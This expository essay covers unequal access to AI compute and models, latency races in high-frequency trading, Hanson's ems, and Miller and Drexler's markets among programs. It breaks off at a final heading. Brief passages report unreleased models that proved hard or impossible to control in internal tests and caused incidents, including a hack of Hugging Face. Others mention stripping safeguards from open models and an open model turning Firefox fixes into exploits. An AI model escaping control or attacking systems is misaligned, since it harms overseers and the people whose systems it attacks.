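By the end of October 2026, the five hyperscalers had also committed to spend more than $3 trillion in later years, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

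The total is rough because it combines short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, the companies report their commitments in different ways, and some of the money is not for data centers, such as Meta's hardware orders and the content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Morgan Stanley also arrived at about $3 trillion, but it counted seven companies, including Nvidia, and only commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some commitments twice.

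Spending on this scale makes it very hard for a new company to catch up by building its own data centers, but it also puts the spenders at risk. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off. If demand turns out lower than the companies expect, they will have to rent out their chips cheaply, which would benefit renters at the owners' expense. After the telecom crash of the early 2000s, companies that had laid too much optical fiber similarly sold its capacity for a fraction of what it had cost.

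For now a shortage looks more likely. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Mantell and Stewart describe an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold, while demand grows much faster. In a shortage, providers have to raise prices, limit use or choose among their customers, and the customers with the largest contracts will probably fare best.

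### Who has the strongest models

Copying weights is easy, so a developer that wants to charge for a model has to keep its weights secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this with their best models. Customers send requests and get back answers, but learn very little about the weights.

Open-weight models give everyone else something nearly as good a few months later. To measure the delay, researchers take the best open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

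How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for cyber skills and for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was about twice as long on those with private questions.

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch's overall index | 4 months |
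| Epoch's index of cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch's furniture test | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a model will do on new work. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers can adjust a model until it does well on them. Either would inflate a model's score, and the difference in the table suggests that the effect is larger for open models.

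All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, another model that is four months behind the public version is seven months behind what the company's staff use.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how the model is used. A shop that wants product descriptions will hardly notice it. But the best scores on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If they rose steadily, a seven-month lag meant a gap of about 36 percentage points, enough to separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. The lag also matters more to people who compete directly with someone who has the better model.

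The best open-weight models come from China, although Chinese companies own only a small fraction of the world's compute. On Epoch's index of cyber skills, for example, the top open model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Giving models away has not made the Chinese developers rich, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Users of open models can keep the weights they have downloaded and depend on developers only for improvements, but a developer can decide to sell its next model instead of publishing it.

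### Running a model on one's own hardware

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download them, but few people have machines that can run the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, for example, is 1.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. A large company or a university can afford that many chips, but hardly any households can.

Smaller models are more practical at home. A high-end gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. If developers compress each weight to half a byte, the card can hold a model with around 60 billion weights, although that leaves little memory for the conversation. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before. Someone with a good gaming computer may therefore be able to run a model about as capable as the ones companies paid to use the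 previous year.

Owning the hardware is often more expensive than renting it, because most people's machines would be idle most of the time. A cloud company can share each chip among many customers and keep it busy all day. Many users of open models therefore pay somebody else to run them. These users still have more choice than users of a closed model. Any cloud company can offer the same weights, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can switch to another without changing models.

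### A billion users and very unequal amounts of thinking

Buying use of a model is by far the most common form of access. Epoch estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products, though many of them pay nothing.

Falling prices have helped spread access. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, the price of matching GPT-3.5, a model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch. These figures are for a fixed level of ability. A buyer who always wants the best model saves much less, because the best model keeps changing.

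Even when everyone can buy the same model at the same price, people with more money can buy more thinking. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens. A person who spends $20 a month gets 2 million tokens, which one copy writing 100 tokens a second would produce in under six hours. A company that spends $20 million a month gets 2 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 7,700 copies writing day and night. If the price falls by 90%, each gets ten times as many tokens, but the company still gets a million times as many as the person.

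Faster service also costs more, partly because the machine has to serve fewer customers at once. To produce each token, a machine has to fetch the model's weights from memory, but it can use them for many customers' requests before fetching them again. Suppose a machine takes 25 milliseconds to produce one token for each of 200 customers, and 10 milliseconds if it serves only 20. Each of the 200 customers gets 40 tokens a second, and the machine produces 8,000 in total. With 20 customers, each gets 100 a second, but the machine produces only 2,000, so each token costs four times as much to produce.

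OpenAI charges more for faster answers and for longer thinking. It has offered a 50% discount on requests that can wait up to 24 hours. In December 2024 it launched a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT, at ten times the price of its standard subscription, which included a version of o1 that used more compute on each question.

The developers themselves have the most compute. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training new models. At the end of that year, each half would have been about 870,000 H100-equivalents. One half served around a billion people, or one chip for every 1,150 of them. If 4,000 employees shared the other half, each would have had about 220 chips. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the users later get the models that the research produces, but they don't choose what to research, as the employees and their managers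 do.

How much this inequality matters depends on whether extra thinking keeps helping. Someone who wants to understand a blood test needs one good answer, and 7,700 copies of the model would add little. A cheap chatbot may even reduce an old inequality here, because rich people could always call a specialist. But a drug company can use thousands of copies to examine thousands of molecules, and a law firm can have them search millions of documents for a weakness in the other side's case. A small opposing firm with access to the same model may still lose because it can't afford to run it for as long.

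### When the owner changes the terms

A customer who pays for access to a model can also lose it. In June 2025 the coding startup Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to several Claude models, TechCrunch reported. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic had an understandable reason to keep scarce capacity for other customers, but Windsurf had to find other suppliers within days.

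Companies can also exclude whole groups of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever that company operates. It gave national security as a reason. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could lose access without having done anything wrong.

Users have some leverage because developers want to keep them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after many of them complained. A single small business lacks the leverage of millions of subscribers. It is better protected if it can easily switch to another model, but switching gets harder the more it has adapted its products to one model's behavior.

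### Models that companies keep to themselves

A developer can also decide never to sell a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate over this at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests the models have been difficult or impossible to control. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem. Others want the companies to keep future models for internal use, or to stop training new ones.

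Some of those who favor internal use would compromise by letting outsiders benefit from the strongest models through products for businesses, science, mathematics and other fields, without giving them general access to the models. In one early example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Everyone can read the proof, but Anthropic decided who could use the model and on which problem. If this became normal, outsiders would receive some of the strongest models' results, but a few companies would choose the questions.

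Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that its responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. Unreleased models recently caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. An internal model also has fewer outsiders looking for its faults.

Keeping models internal would probably make access more unequal even among those who never used the best models. Developers of open models may catch up partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They cannot distill a model that outsiders cannot query, so open models might fall further behind.

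The companies also have financial reasons to release their models. They pay for huge amounts of compute mainly with money from customers and investors, who both expect products. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. A company that kept its best model for internal use could still profit from it, such as by using it to design better products. That would reduce the financial pressure to release the model but increase the company's advantage over everyone else.

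### Competition and misuse

Open-weight models limit the power of the companies that sell closed ones. If Anthropic or OpenAI doubled its prices, many customers could switch to an open model that is a few months behind. Companies can also train an open model on knowledge they would never give to a supplier. The chemical firm that refuses to let a developer train on its process notes could fine-tune an open model on its own machines and keep the result. Governments also have reason to want models that no foreign company can switch off.

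This independence has limits. A country that runs an open model in its own data centers still needs chips, which probably come from TSMC's factories, and will want the next model when it comes out. But it can keep using the model it has during a dispute, and the seller of a closed model knows this when negotiating with it.

The main argument against open weights is that developers lose control over how people use their models. The seller of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it unobserved, and can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

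Keeping weights secret would not prevent all misuse, because attackers might still buy access to a closed model from an illicit reseller. One country's ban on publishing weights would also do little about models from other countries, and the strongest open models come from China.

In an experiment by Epoch, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the web browser Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Programmers publish these fixes before most users receive the update, and the changes show attackers where to look. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click by the victim. A petty criminal can now afford work that once took a skilled specialist.

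Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. If a closed model can find a kind of flaw six or seven months before open models can, its developer can first offer the model to the people who maintain important software. This is a good reason to delay publishing the weights of a model with dangerous new abilities, even for people who generally favor openness, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model that only does what other open models already do. The delay also helps only if the fixes reach users in time. In the Firefox experiment, the programmers had already fixed the flaws, and sending out the updates sooner would have protected users from attackers with any model.

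## What happens when some agents are faster than others

A customer who pays for faster service gets each answer sooner. The value of that speed depends on whether anyone else is trying to act on the same answer. A translator who works twice as fast finishes twice as many pages, whatever other translators do. But when the first to act takes everything, a lead of a millisecond can be worth as much as a lead of a week.

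### Being fast and being first

Suppose a translator earns $20 a page and translates ten pages a day. Software that doubles her speed can raise her income from $200 a day to $400 at most. If every translator buys the same software, competition may push the price down to $12 a page. She would then earn $240 a day, and her customers would get much of the benefit through lower prices.

Now suppose a seller offers a painting worth $10,000 for $9,000 to the first person who replies. Speed matters here only relative to the other buyers, because the first to reply gains $1,000 whether they lead by a second or an hour, and everyone else gains nothing.

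In ordinary work, people can buy speed until more would cost more than it earns. Sandberg points out that in a winner-take-all race, buying more than that can be worthwhile, at least for a while, because slower competitors drop out. Suppose two trading firms compete for opportunities worth $10 million a year, and a faster connection costs $3 million a year. If the firms are equally fast, each wins half of the opportunities, but if one is faster, it wins them all. The table shows what a firm would earn.

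| | Rival keeps its old connection | Rival buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its old connection | $5 million | $0 |
| Firm buys the faster one | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm earns $2 million more by buying, whatever its rival does, so both buy and each ends up with $2 million instead of $5 million. They are still equally fast, so they will face the same choice the next time connections improve.

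The winner of a race can also gain far more than its extra speed is worth to everyone else. Sandberg cites Bostrom's observation that the value of a discovery lies in having the solution earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a new drug is worth $10 million a week to patients, and the first company to patent it will make $500 million in profit. If one company beats its rival by a week, patients gain $10 million and the company gains $500 million. Both companies therefore have reason to spend much more on speed than patients would gain from it.

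Competitors in such a race are tempted to cut checking, because it takes time now and its benefits come later. Sandberg describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which several teams race to build the first AI capable of transforming society. If safety work slows a team down, the teams tend to produce an unsafe system. The risk increases when teams know about one another's progress, presumably because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping a test would put it ahead. Competition has had a similar but milder effect among software companies, which often rush a basic product to market and then find its security and privacy flaws hard to fix.

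### How trading programs race

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Some firms keep offers in the book so that other people can trade immediately. These firms sell for slightly more than they pay and earn the difference, called the spread. A market has high liquidity if people can trade large amounts quickly without paying a wide spread or moving the price much.

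Suppose such a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for $100.05 each. Then the price of futures on the index jumps in Chicago, so the fund's shares are now worth $100.20. The firm tries to cancel its offer. At the same moment, other firms send orders to buy at the old price, hoping to make $150. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If nine equally fast firms try to buy, the seller has only a one-in-ten chance of canceling in time. It has to charge everyone a wider spread to cover such losses.

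In latency arbitrage, a trader profits by reacting to a price change before others do (latency is the delay between sending a signal and getting the response). Everyone in the race sees the same price change and understands what it means, so the winner profits only by acting sooner.

High-frequency trading firms, whose programs place and cancel orders without waiting for a person, spend heavily on small speed advantages. In 2010 a company finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago for an estimated $300 million. It cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

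As traders invested in speed between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price mismatch between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the matching fund in New York fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. The profit on each unit traded barely changed, so traders had to be much faster to earn the same amount.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary trading records show who won a race but not who lost, because they omit orders that arrive too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this problem with a complete set of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including replies telling traders that an order or cancellation had failed. The set contains about 2.2 billion messages and covers the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The economists counted a race when at least two participants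 acted on the same share at the same price at almost exactly the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Random delays inside the exchange's computers can change the result of races this close. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these shares.

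Such margins leave almost no time for checking. A firm that spent 20 microseconds testing an order before sending it would lose a typical race. Firms evidently accept some mistakes in order to be early, since about 20% of races were unprofitable one second later.

A 10-microsecond lead also leaves no time for much intelligence. Even Gemini 4 Argon takes 290 milliseconds to produce its first token, which is 29,000 times as long. A simple program built for one kind of trade would beat it every time, though an AI model might still design that program or decide when to use it.

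The average race was worth only about £2, but the 537 races a day in a single company's shares brought in more than £1,000. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so much of the competition was among them. By volume, they made about 80% of the trades against outdated offers but had supplied only 42% of those offers, so on balance they took money from firms outside the top six.

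Races between fast traders cost other investors about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain ($2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. They conclude that ordinary households need not worry about the cost to their savings, although large investors might. Speed gave a few firms a steady income at other traders' expense, but it did not let them decide which companies other people could invest in or what those companies did.

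### Price swings faster than people can react

Prices can also rise or fall too quickly for anyone to intervene. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US stock data for such events. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017) sets out the criteria they used. The price had to move in one direction at least ten times before reversing, and by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. For a $50 share, that means a change of more than 40 cents.

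Johnson's group found 18,520 of these swings between 2006 and 2011. They became substantially more common as their durations fell below human response times, which suggested that machines were responsible. Sandberg summarizes a possible mechanism, in which the whole market's behavior seems to change when there are more programs than strategies and too little time to process information. Many programs may then follow the same strategy and all sell at once.

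However, a person may still have started a price swing that is too fast for people to stop. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, examined 5,529 swings from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, one order moved the price by at least 0.5%, most of the 0.8% needed to count as a swing. A large order can do this when there are few offers in the order book, and a person can place one as easily as a program can. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious limitation because the swings may last milliseconds.

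In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) repeated the analysis with much more precise timestamps. Using 100 heavily traded US stocks in each year, they found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Nearly a third of the 2021 swings, mostly in American Airlines shares, happened on January 28 during a short squeeze, in which rising prices force traders who have bet against a stock to buy it. Even without that day, 2021 had almost twice as many swings as 2014.

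The largest jumps in quoted prices tended to come with small amounts of trading, and spreads widened before the swings began. Both findings suggest a brief shortage of offers. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders typically cause the shortage by canceling offers, and an order to buy or sell then moves the price a long way. Both people and programs can cancel offers in this way. The data did not include the full order book, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

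Speed probably affects who can respond to a price swing more than what starts it. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the swings almost completely reversed after a single trade. By the time a person noticed the low price, a program would already have bought the shares.

It is less clear whether these swings matter outside the stocks in which they occur. Levine and colleagues counted 13 of them in the three minutes before a sudden swing in the market for US government bonds on October 15, 2014, compared with an average of 2.5 in the same three minutes of the previous ten weekdays. They argue that the stock swings contributed to the bond swing, but nervousness among traders that morning could have caused both.

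### What other investors gained from automation

Automated trading also made markets cheaper to use. In early 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to publish each stock's best prices automatically, a job that traders known as specialists had done by hand. This gave trading programs faster feedback and led to more automated trading. The exchange introduced the change for different stocks at different times, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) could separate its effect from those of other changes in the market.

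Spreads narrowed for the stocks of large companies. The effect for smaller companies was not significant, although the test was weaker for them. The firms supplying offers earned more revenue from each trade even though they charged less, because they lost less to traders with better information. A program that quickly updates its own offers is harder to exploit, so speed can protect a trader as well as help it exploit others.

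Aquilina and colleagues agree that the shift from human to electronic trading reduced costs overall, but add that most of the reduction seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. That timing makes sense, because investors benefit when a price takes a second to update instead of a minute, but it is hard to see what they gain when it takes 5 microseconds instead of 10.

### Changing the rules of the race

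The rule of serving the first order first dates from when people did the trading and nobody could exploit a lead of 5 microseconds. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing this rule with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at one price that balances supply and demand.

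In the earlier example, nine firms wanted to buy shares worth $100.20 for $100.05. With batch auctions, their orders would all arrive in time for the same auction. A firm that bid $100.05 would lose to one that bid $100.10, and competition would push the price close to $100.20. The seller would also have until the end of the interval to cancel. The firms would compete on price and gain almost nothing from arriving first.

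A faster firm would still have an advantage when news arrived so late in an interval that only it could get an order in. With a lead of 5 microseconds and an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that would happen for about one piece of news in 20,000.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that changing the design of markets to eliminate latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. Few people would notice if the new design made them wait a tenth of a second. A larger obstacle to the change is that some firms profit from the present rules and have good reason to defend them.

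The proposal removes most of the advantage of having the fastest equipment without slowing any trader's equipment. How much power an agent gains from speed therefore depends partly on rules that people can change.

### Hanson's society of minds at different speeds

Traders use fast programs to compete, but their own minds all run at about the same speed. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* considers a society of emulated human brains, or ems, that run at different speeds.

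In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that ems could run anywhere from a million times slower to a million times faster than people, at a cost proportional to their speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that cost rises with speed because an em that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, though about the same memory. For very slow ems, memory would become the main cost, and slowing them down further would save little.

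If cost is proportional to speed, a subjective hour of an em's thinking costs the same at any speed. For the same price, an employer could run one em at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 ems at human speed. The fast em is the better choice only if the work has to be done in sequence or goes better when one mind does all of it.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives several examples of such work. Companies would use fast ems when racing a competitor to finish a project. They would also want fast negotiators, who could think longer before each reply. And they might have one fast em write a whole complicated program, because several slower ems would have to keep explaining their parts to one another.

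Managers would run faster than their staff for the same reason. Hanson suggests that one very fast em could fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organization. That would remove much of the limit on how much headquarters can process.

Ems who often talk to one another would benefit from running at similar speeds, so that none has to wait long for a reply. Hanson therefore expects ems to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below it. Ems at each speed would develop their own culture, and faster ems would have higher status. Typical ems would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so they would live through several millennia in the few years people would take to adjust to them.

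Differences in speed would affect politics too. Hanson thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might work better. An em running 1,000 times faster than another could then have 1,000 times as many votes. Since speed costs money, this would come close to selling votes.

Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers can emulate brains cheaply and run the copies at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them much. It also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. This last assumption already looks wrong, because AI models can do a large share of people's intellectual work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

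The detailed forecast is therefore unlikely to come true, but much of the reasoning about speed does not depend on brain emulation. It applies to any agents that can buy more speed and lose something by waiting. The main difference is that faster service from today's AI models costs more per token, which gives buyers even more reason to save high speeds for races and for work that has to happen in order.

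### Leaving slow participants out

Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction. Suppose several companies' programs are arranging a delivery, and agreeing on a plan takes 20 rounds of messages. If each round takes a second, they finish in 20 seconds. If one company instead relies on an employee who takes five minutes to reply each round, they need an hour and 40 minutes.

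The others could save nearly all of that time by asking the employee to approve the finished plan. The employee could still veto it, but would no longer see the alternatives that the programs rejected. This could happen just because everyone wants the delivery arranged quickly, even if nobody wants the employee to lose influence.

Milder versions are already common. Sandberg notes that organizations sideline people who respond slowly, and that engineers design systems to make as few requests as possible to slow components. He also thinks people must be able to respond to one another meaningfully to take part in a society. In Hanson's world, a slow em can move to faster hardware for an important meeting, but a person would have to send a program or accept a summary.

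However, leaving someone out works only if the others can manage without them. A supplier with one large customer will wait a day for that customer's answer, no matter how fast its own programs are. People who control money, hold legal authority or know something no one else knows can make fast agents wait. People who are slow and easy to replace are most at risk of being left out.

Slow participants can also benefit from rules about timing. If a city accepts comments on a building plan for 30 days and reads none of them until the end, a resident who takes three weeks to write one has the same chance as a company whose program writes one in a minute. As in a batch auction, submitting earlier within the window gives no advantage. The rule would not protect residents from the company's greater throughput, though, because the company could still send a thousand comments.

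### How far the market case applies elsewhere

Stock trading is unusual because it combines three conditions: several rivals notice the same opportunity, only one of them can take it, and taking it requires almost nothing except speed. Most work lacks at least one of these. A hairdresser who finishes first does not get the other hairdressers' customers, and a client choosing an architect will usually wait a week for a better design.

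Computer security comes closer, because attacks like those in the Firefox experiment succeed only if they arrive before users install the fix. An attacker who finishes a day sooner can reach more victims but still doesn't win everything, since anyone who has already updated is safe from that flaw.

Negotiation is a less obvious case, because neither side has to act first. If both sides have a day to respond, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person gets the equivalent of almost three years to think. That could be a large advantage in negotiating a contract with hundreds of clauses. It would help much less in haggling over a used car, where the main unknown is the lowest price the seller will accept, which a buyer can't work out for certain just by thinking longer.

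Acting early can also mean acting on poor information. In 2013, the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg explains that traders who stop to double-check such a signal are too slow. Once the price starts moving, even a trader who knows the truth may do better by following the others.

Outside a race, speed can instead let people decide later. If a shop has to order its umbrellas by noon on Friday, a team that needs three days to prepare the order must rely on Tuesday's weather forecast, while a program that needs a minute can use Friday's. Whether a fast agent acts on more information or less therefore depends largely on who sets the deadline. A supplier's deadline leaves it more time to learn, but a rival who might act at any moment may force it to act before it has learned much.

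Starting first does not always mean finishing first, either. Sandberg cites work by Gottbrath and colleagues (1999) on long calculations during periods when computers are improving quickly. Suppose a calculation would take four years on today's computer, and new computers are twice as fast each year. A team that starts now and keeps its machine will finish in four years, but a team that waits a year and buys a new computer will need only two more years, so it will finish a year earlier.

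## How networked machine agents could coordinate

A delivery company might run one machine agent for each of its 100 vans. When a street floods, the agent in the nearest van gets the information first, and some parcels have to move to another van. The company could have every agent report to one central system that plans all the routes. It could use ten district agents, each managing ten vans, with one agent supervising them. Or it could let the van agents make deals with one another.

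### Hubs, hierarchies and networks

Connecting n agents to a hub takes n links, while connecting every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, because each agent has n − 1 possible partners and each link joins two agents. A hierarchy needs slightly more links than a hub.

| Agents | Links to one hub | Links in a hierarchy with ten per manager | Links between all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 4,950 |
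| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 499,500 |

A full network may be more practical for large groups than these totals suggest, because they don't show where the messages go. A hub has to handle all 100 links. In the full network, each van has 99 links but may use only three or four, because a van in the north of the city seldom needs anything from one in the south.

The arrangements also differ in how they use what the van's agent knows. A central system can find the best plan for all the vans at once, but it plans badly if the agents leave out something relevant, such as a customer who never answers the front door. It also falls behind if reports arrive faster than it can process them, and if it breaks down, every van is without a plan.

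In a hierarchy, the district agent can move parcels among its own ten vans immediately and send a summary upward. But if it reports only that the district is running late, the top agent cannot tell that a van just across the district border has room. A mistake in the summary also misleads everyone who relies on it.

In a market, the van's agent offers to pay a neighbor to take the parcels. The neighbor needs to know the price and the addresses but not the reason, like the tin users in Hayek's account of prices. However, separate deals can interfere with one another. Twenty agents may all avoid the flood by the same side street and block it, because none can see the others' plans.

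Teams of coding agents face trade-offs similar to those engineers know from ordinary computer networks, according to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). If a central planner assigns tasks in advance, the whole team may have to wait for its slowest member. Agents that choose their own tasks can work around a slow one, but they send more messages and sometimes overwrite one another's files.

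### Programs that buy and sell

Miller and Drexler's proposal for a market among programs began with a problem programmers had already faced. Early programs were small enough for one person to plan. As they grew, one part would change data that another part relied on, and the program would fail. Programmers responded with encapsulation, the practice of hiding a program's internals behind a fixed interface. Other programs can send requests through the interface but cannot read or alter anything behind it.

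*Markets and Computation* treats encapsulation as a property right. A program can plan how to use its data if no other program can interfere with it, just as a farmer can plan around a field that nobody else may plow. A computer can protect this right more strongly than a court can, because it can make trespass impossible instead of only punishing it. In the design that Miller and Drexler favored, a program can contact another only if it created that program, received access from its own creator, or was given access by a program that already had it.

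Encapsulation protected data, but a program could still take a larger share of processor time by copying itself. If four programs take equal turns on a processor, each gets 25% of the time. If one of them starts six copies of itself, ten programs take turns, and the original and its copies get 70%. Miller and Drexler wanted to extend ownership to processor time and memory. Machine owners would charge programs for them, programs would charge one another for services, and the final user would pay the total. A program could still copy itself, but each copy would have to pay for the processor time and memory it used.

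Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering* (1988) describes how charging for processor time could begin. An auction gives each slice of time to the highest bidder, who pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a program can't gain by bidding more or less than the slice is worth to it. If a slice is worth 5 cents to a program and the highest rival bid is 3 cents, the program gains 2 cents by bidding 5, but would lose the auction by bidding 2. If it bid 8 cents against a rival's 6, it would win but pay 6 cents for something worth 5.

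A program that isn't running cannot raise its bid, so one that bid too little might wait forever. Drexler and Miller solve this by letting bids rise automatically over time. The bid for a routine backup could start at zero and rise by one cent a minute. If the other programs kept bidding 5 cents, the backup would run after a little more than five minutes, as long as it had the money.

Programs would rent memory, and a program that others depend on could charge them a fee to cover its rent. Programs that could not pay would be removed from memory. This would also clear away useless programs that remain only because they refer to one another. For example, three such programs might sit on three companies' machines, each holding a reference to the next in a loop. No company could tell that the loop is useless without inspecting the others' machines, but since nobody outside the loop pays the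 programs, all three would eventually run out of money for rent.

### One purchase from start to finish

An architect might pay a design program $1 to check a roof beam. The program contains the building rules but cannot calculate stresses, so it pays a stress-analysis program 60 cents to calculate them.

1. The analysis program rents memory for 4 cents.
2. It needs ten slices of processor time and bids 5 cents for each. The next-highest bid is always 3 cents, so it pays 30 cents.
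3. It returns the result and has 26 cents left, which goes to its author as a royalty.
4. The design program spends 20 of its remaining 40 cents on its own processor time and memory, and its author gets the other 20.

The machine's owner receives 54 cents and the two authors share 46. Neither program needs information about how the other works, and the design program can switch if a rival offers the same analysis for 50 cents. If someone else needs the processor urgently and bids 7 cents, the analysis waits. No central scheduler has to compare the two jobs. However, a bid reflects the bidder's budget as well as the job's importance, so an advertiser's calculation could run before a more important one from a hospital.

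Arranging a trade also costs something. If the bargaining and bookkeeping cost a tenth of a cent, they use up half the value of a job worth a fifth of a cent, but hardly matter for the architect's dollar. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small programs to band together into the equivalent of firms, so that the computational economy would consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1937 that the cost of trading explains why firms exist even though markets work well.

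Nobody has built the whole system. In 1988, *Markets and Computation* attributed this to the overhead, which wasn't worth it in small systems, and to better programming tools, which had let people manage without markets. Parts of the idea have been useful, though. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, by Stokely, Winget and colleagues, describes a system at Google in which users bid for long-term shares of the company's computers. A program simulates an auction to find one price for each resource. This market is partly centralized, since the users know what they need but one program calculates the prices.

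### Knowledge that earns its own computing power

Miller and Drexler expected society to put "more and more of its knowledge and capabilities in software". They thought people would do so more willingly if they could sell the use of their knowledge without selling copies. By keeping the software on a secure machine that answers questions, an owner could charge for every answer without losing control of a copy. Each piece of knowledge would stay private for a time and then spread, and competition would push the price of using it down toward the cost of the computing.

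That is a fairly good description of how companies now sell AI models by the token while open-weight models follow a few months behind. The forecast was less accurate about who would be paid. Miller and Drexler imagined royalties going to the many people who wrote small, separate programs. A language model combines the work of millions of people into one set of weights, and most of them receive nothing when someone uses the model.

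Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) gives a reason economic activity might follow the knowledge. A good method for running a warehouse earns money for the manager who knows it, but that money can't buy the method space in more human brains. The method spreads only as fast as other people can learn it, and they get parts of it wrong. If a program embodies the method, its earnings can pay for more processor time and exact copies. Successful methods could therefore spread much faster among programs than among firms, even if the programs processed information no faster than people.

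In the two papers, programs could also act as employers and investors. A program able to judge results could hire people to solve problems that need human knowledge. If processor time stayed expensive, it could buy new hardware and lease a room to put it in. Today an agent's earnings belong to whoever runs it, so a person or company still decides whether to add copies. But when an extra copy would clearly make money, competition may leave the owner little choice but to add it.

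### Civilization as a superintelligence

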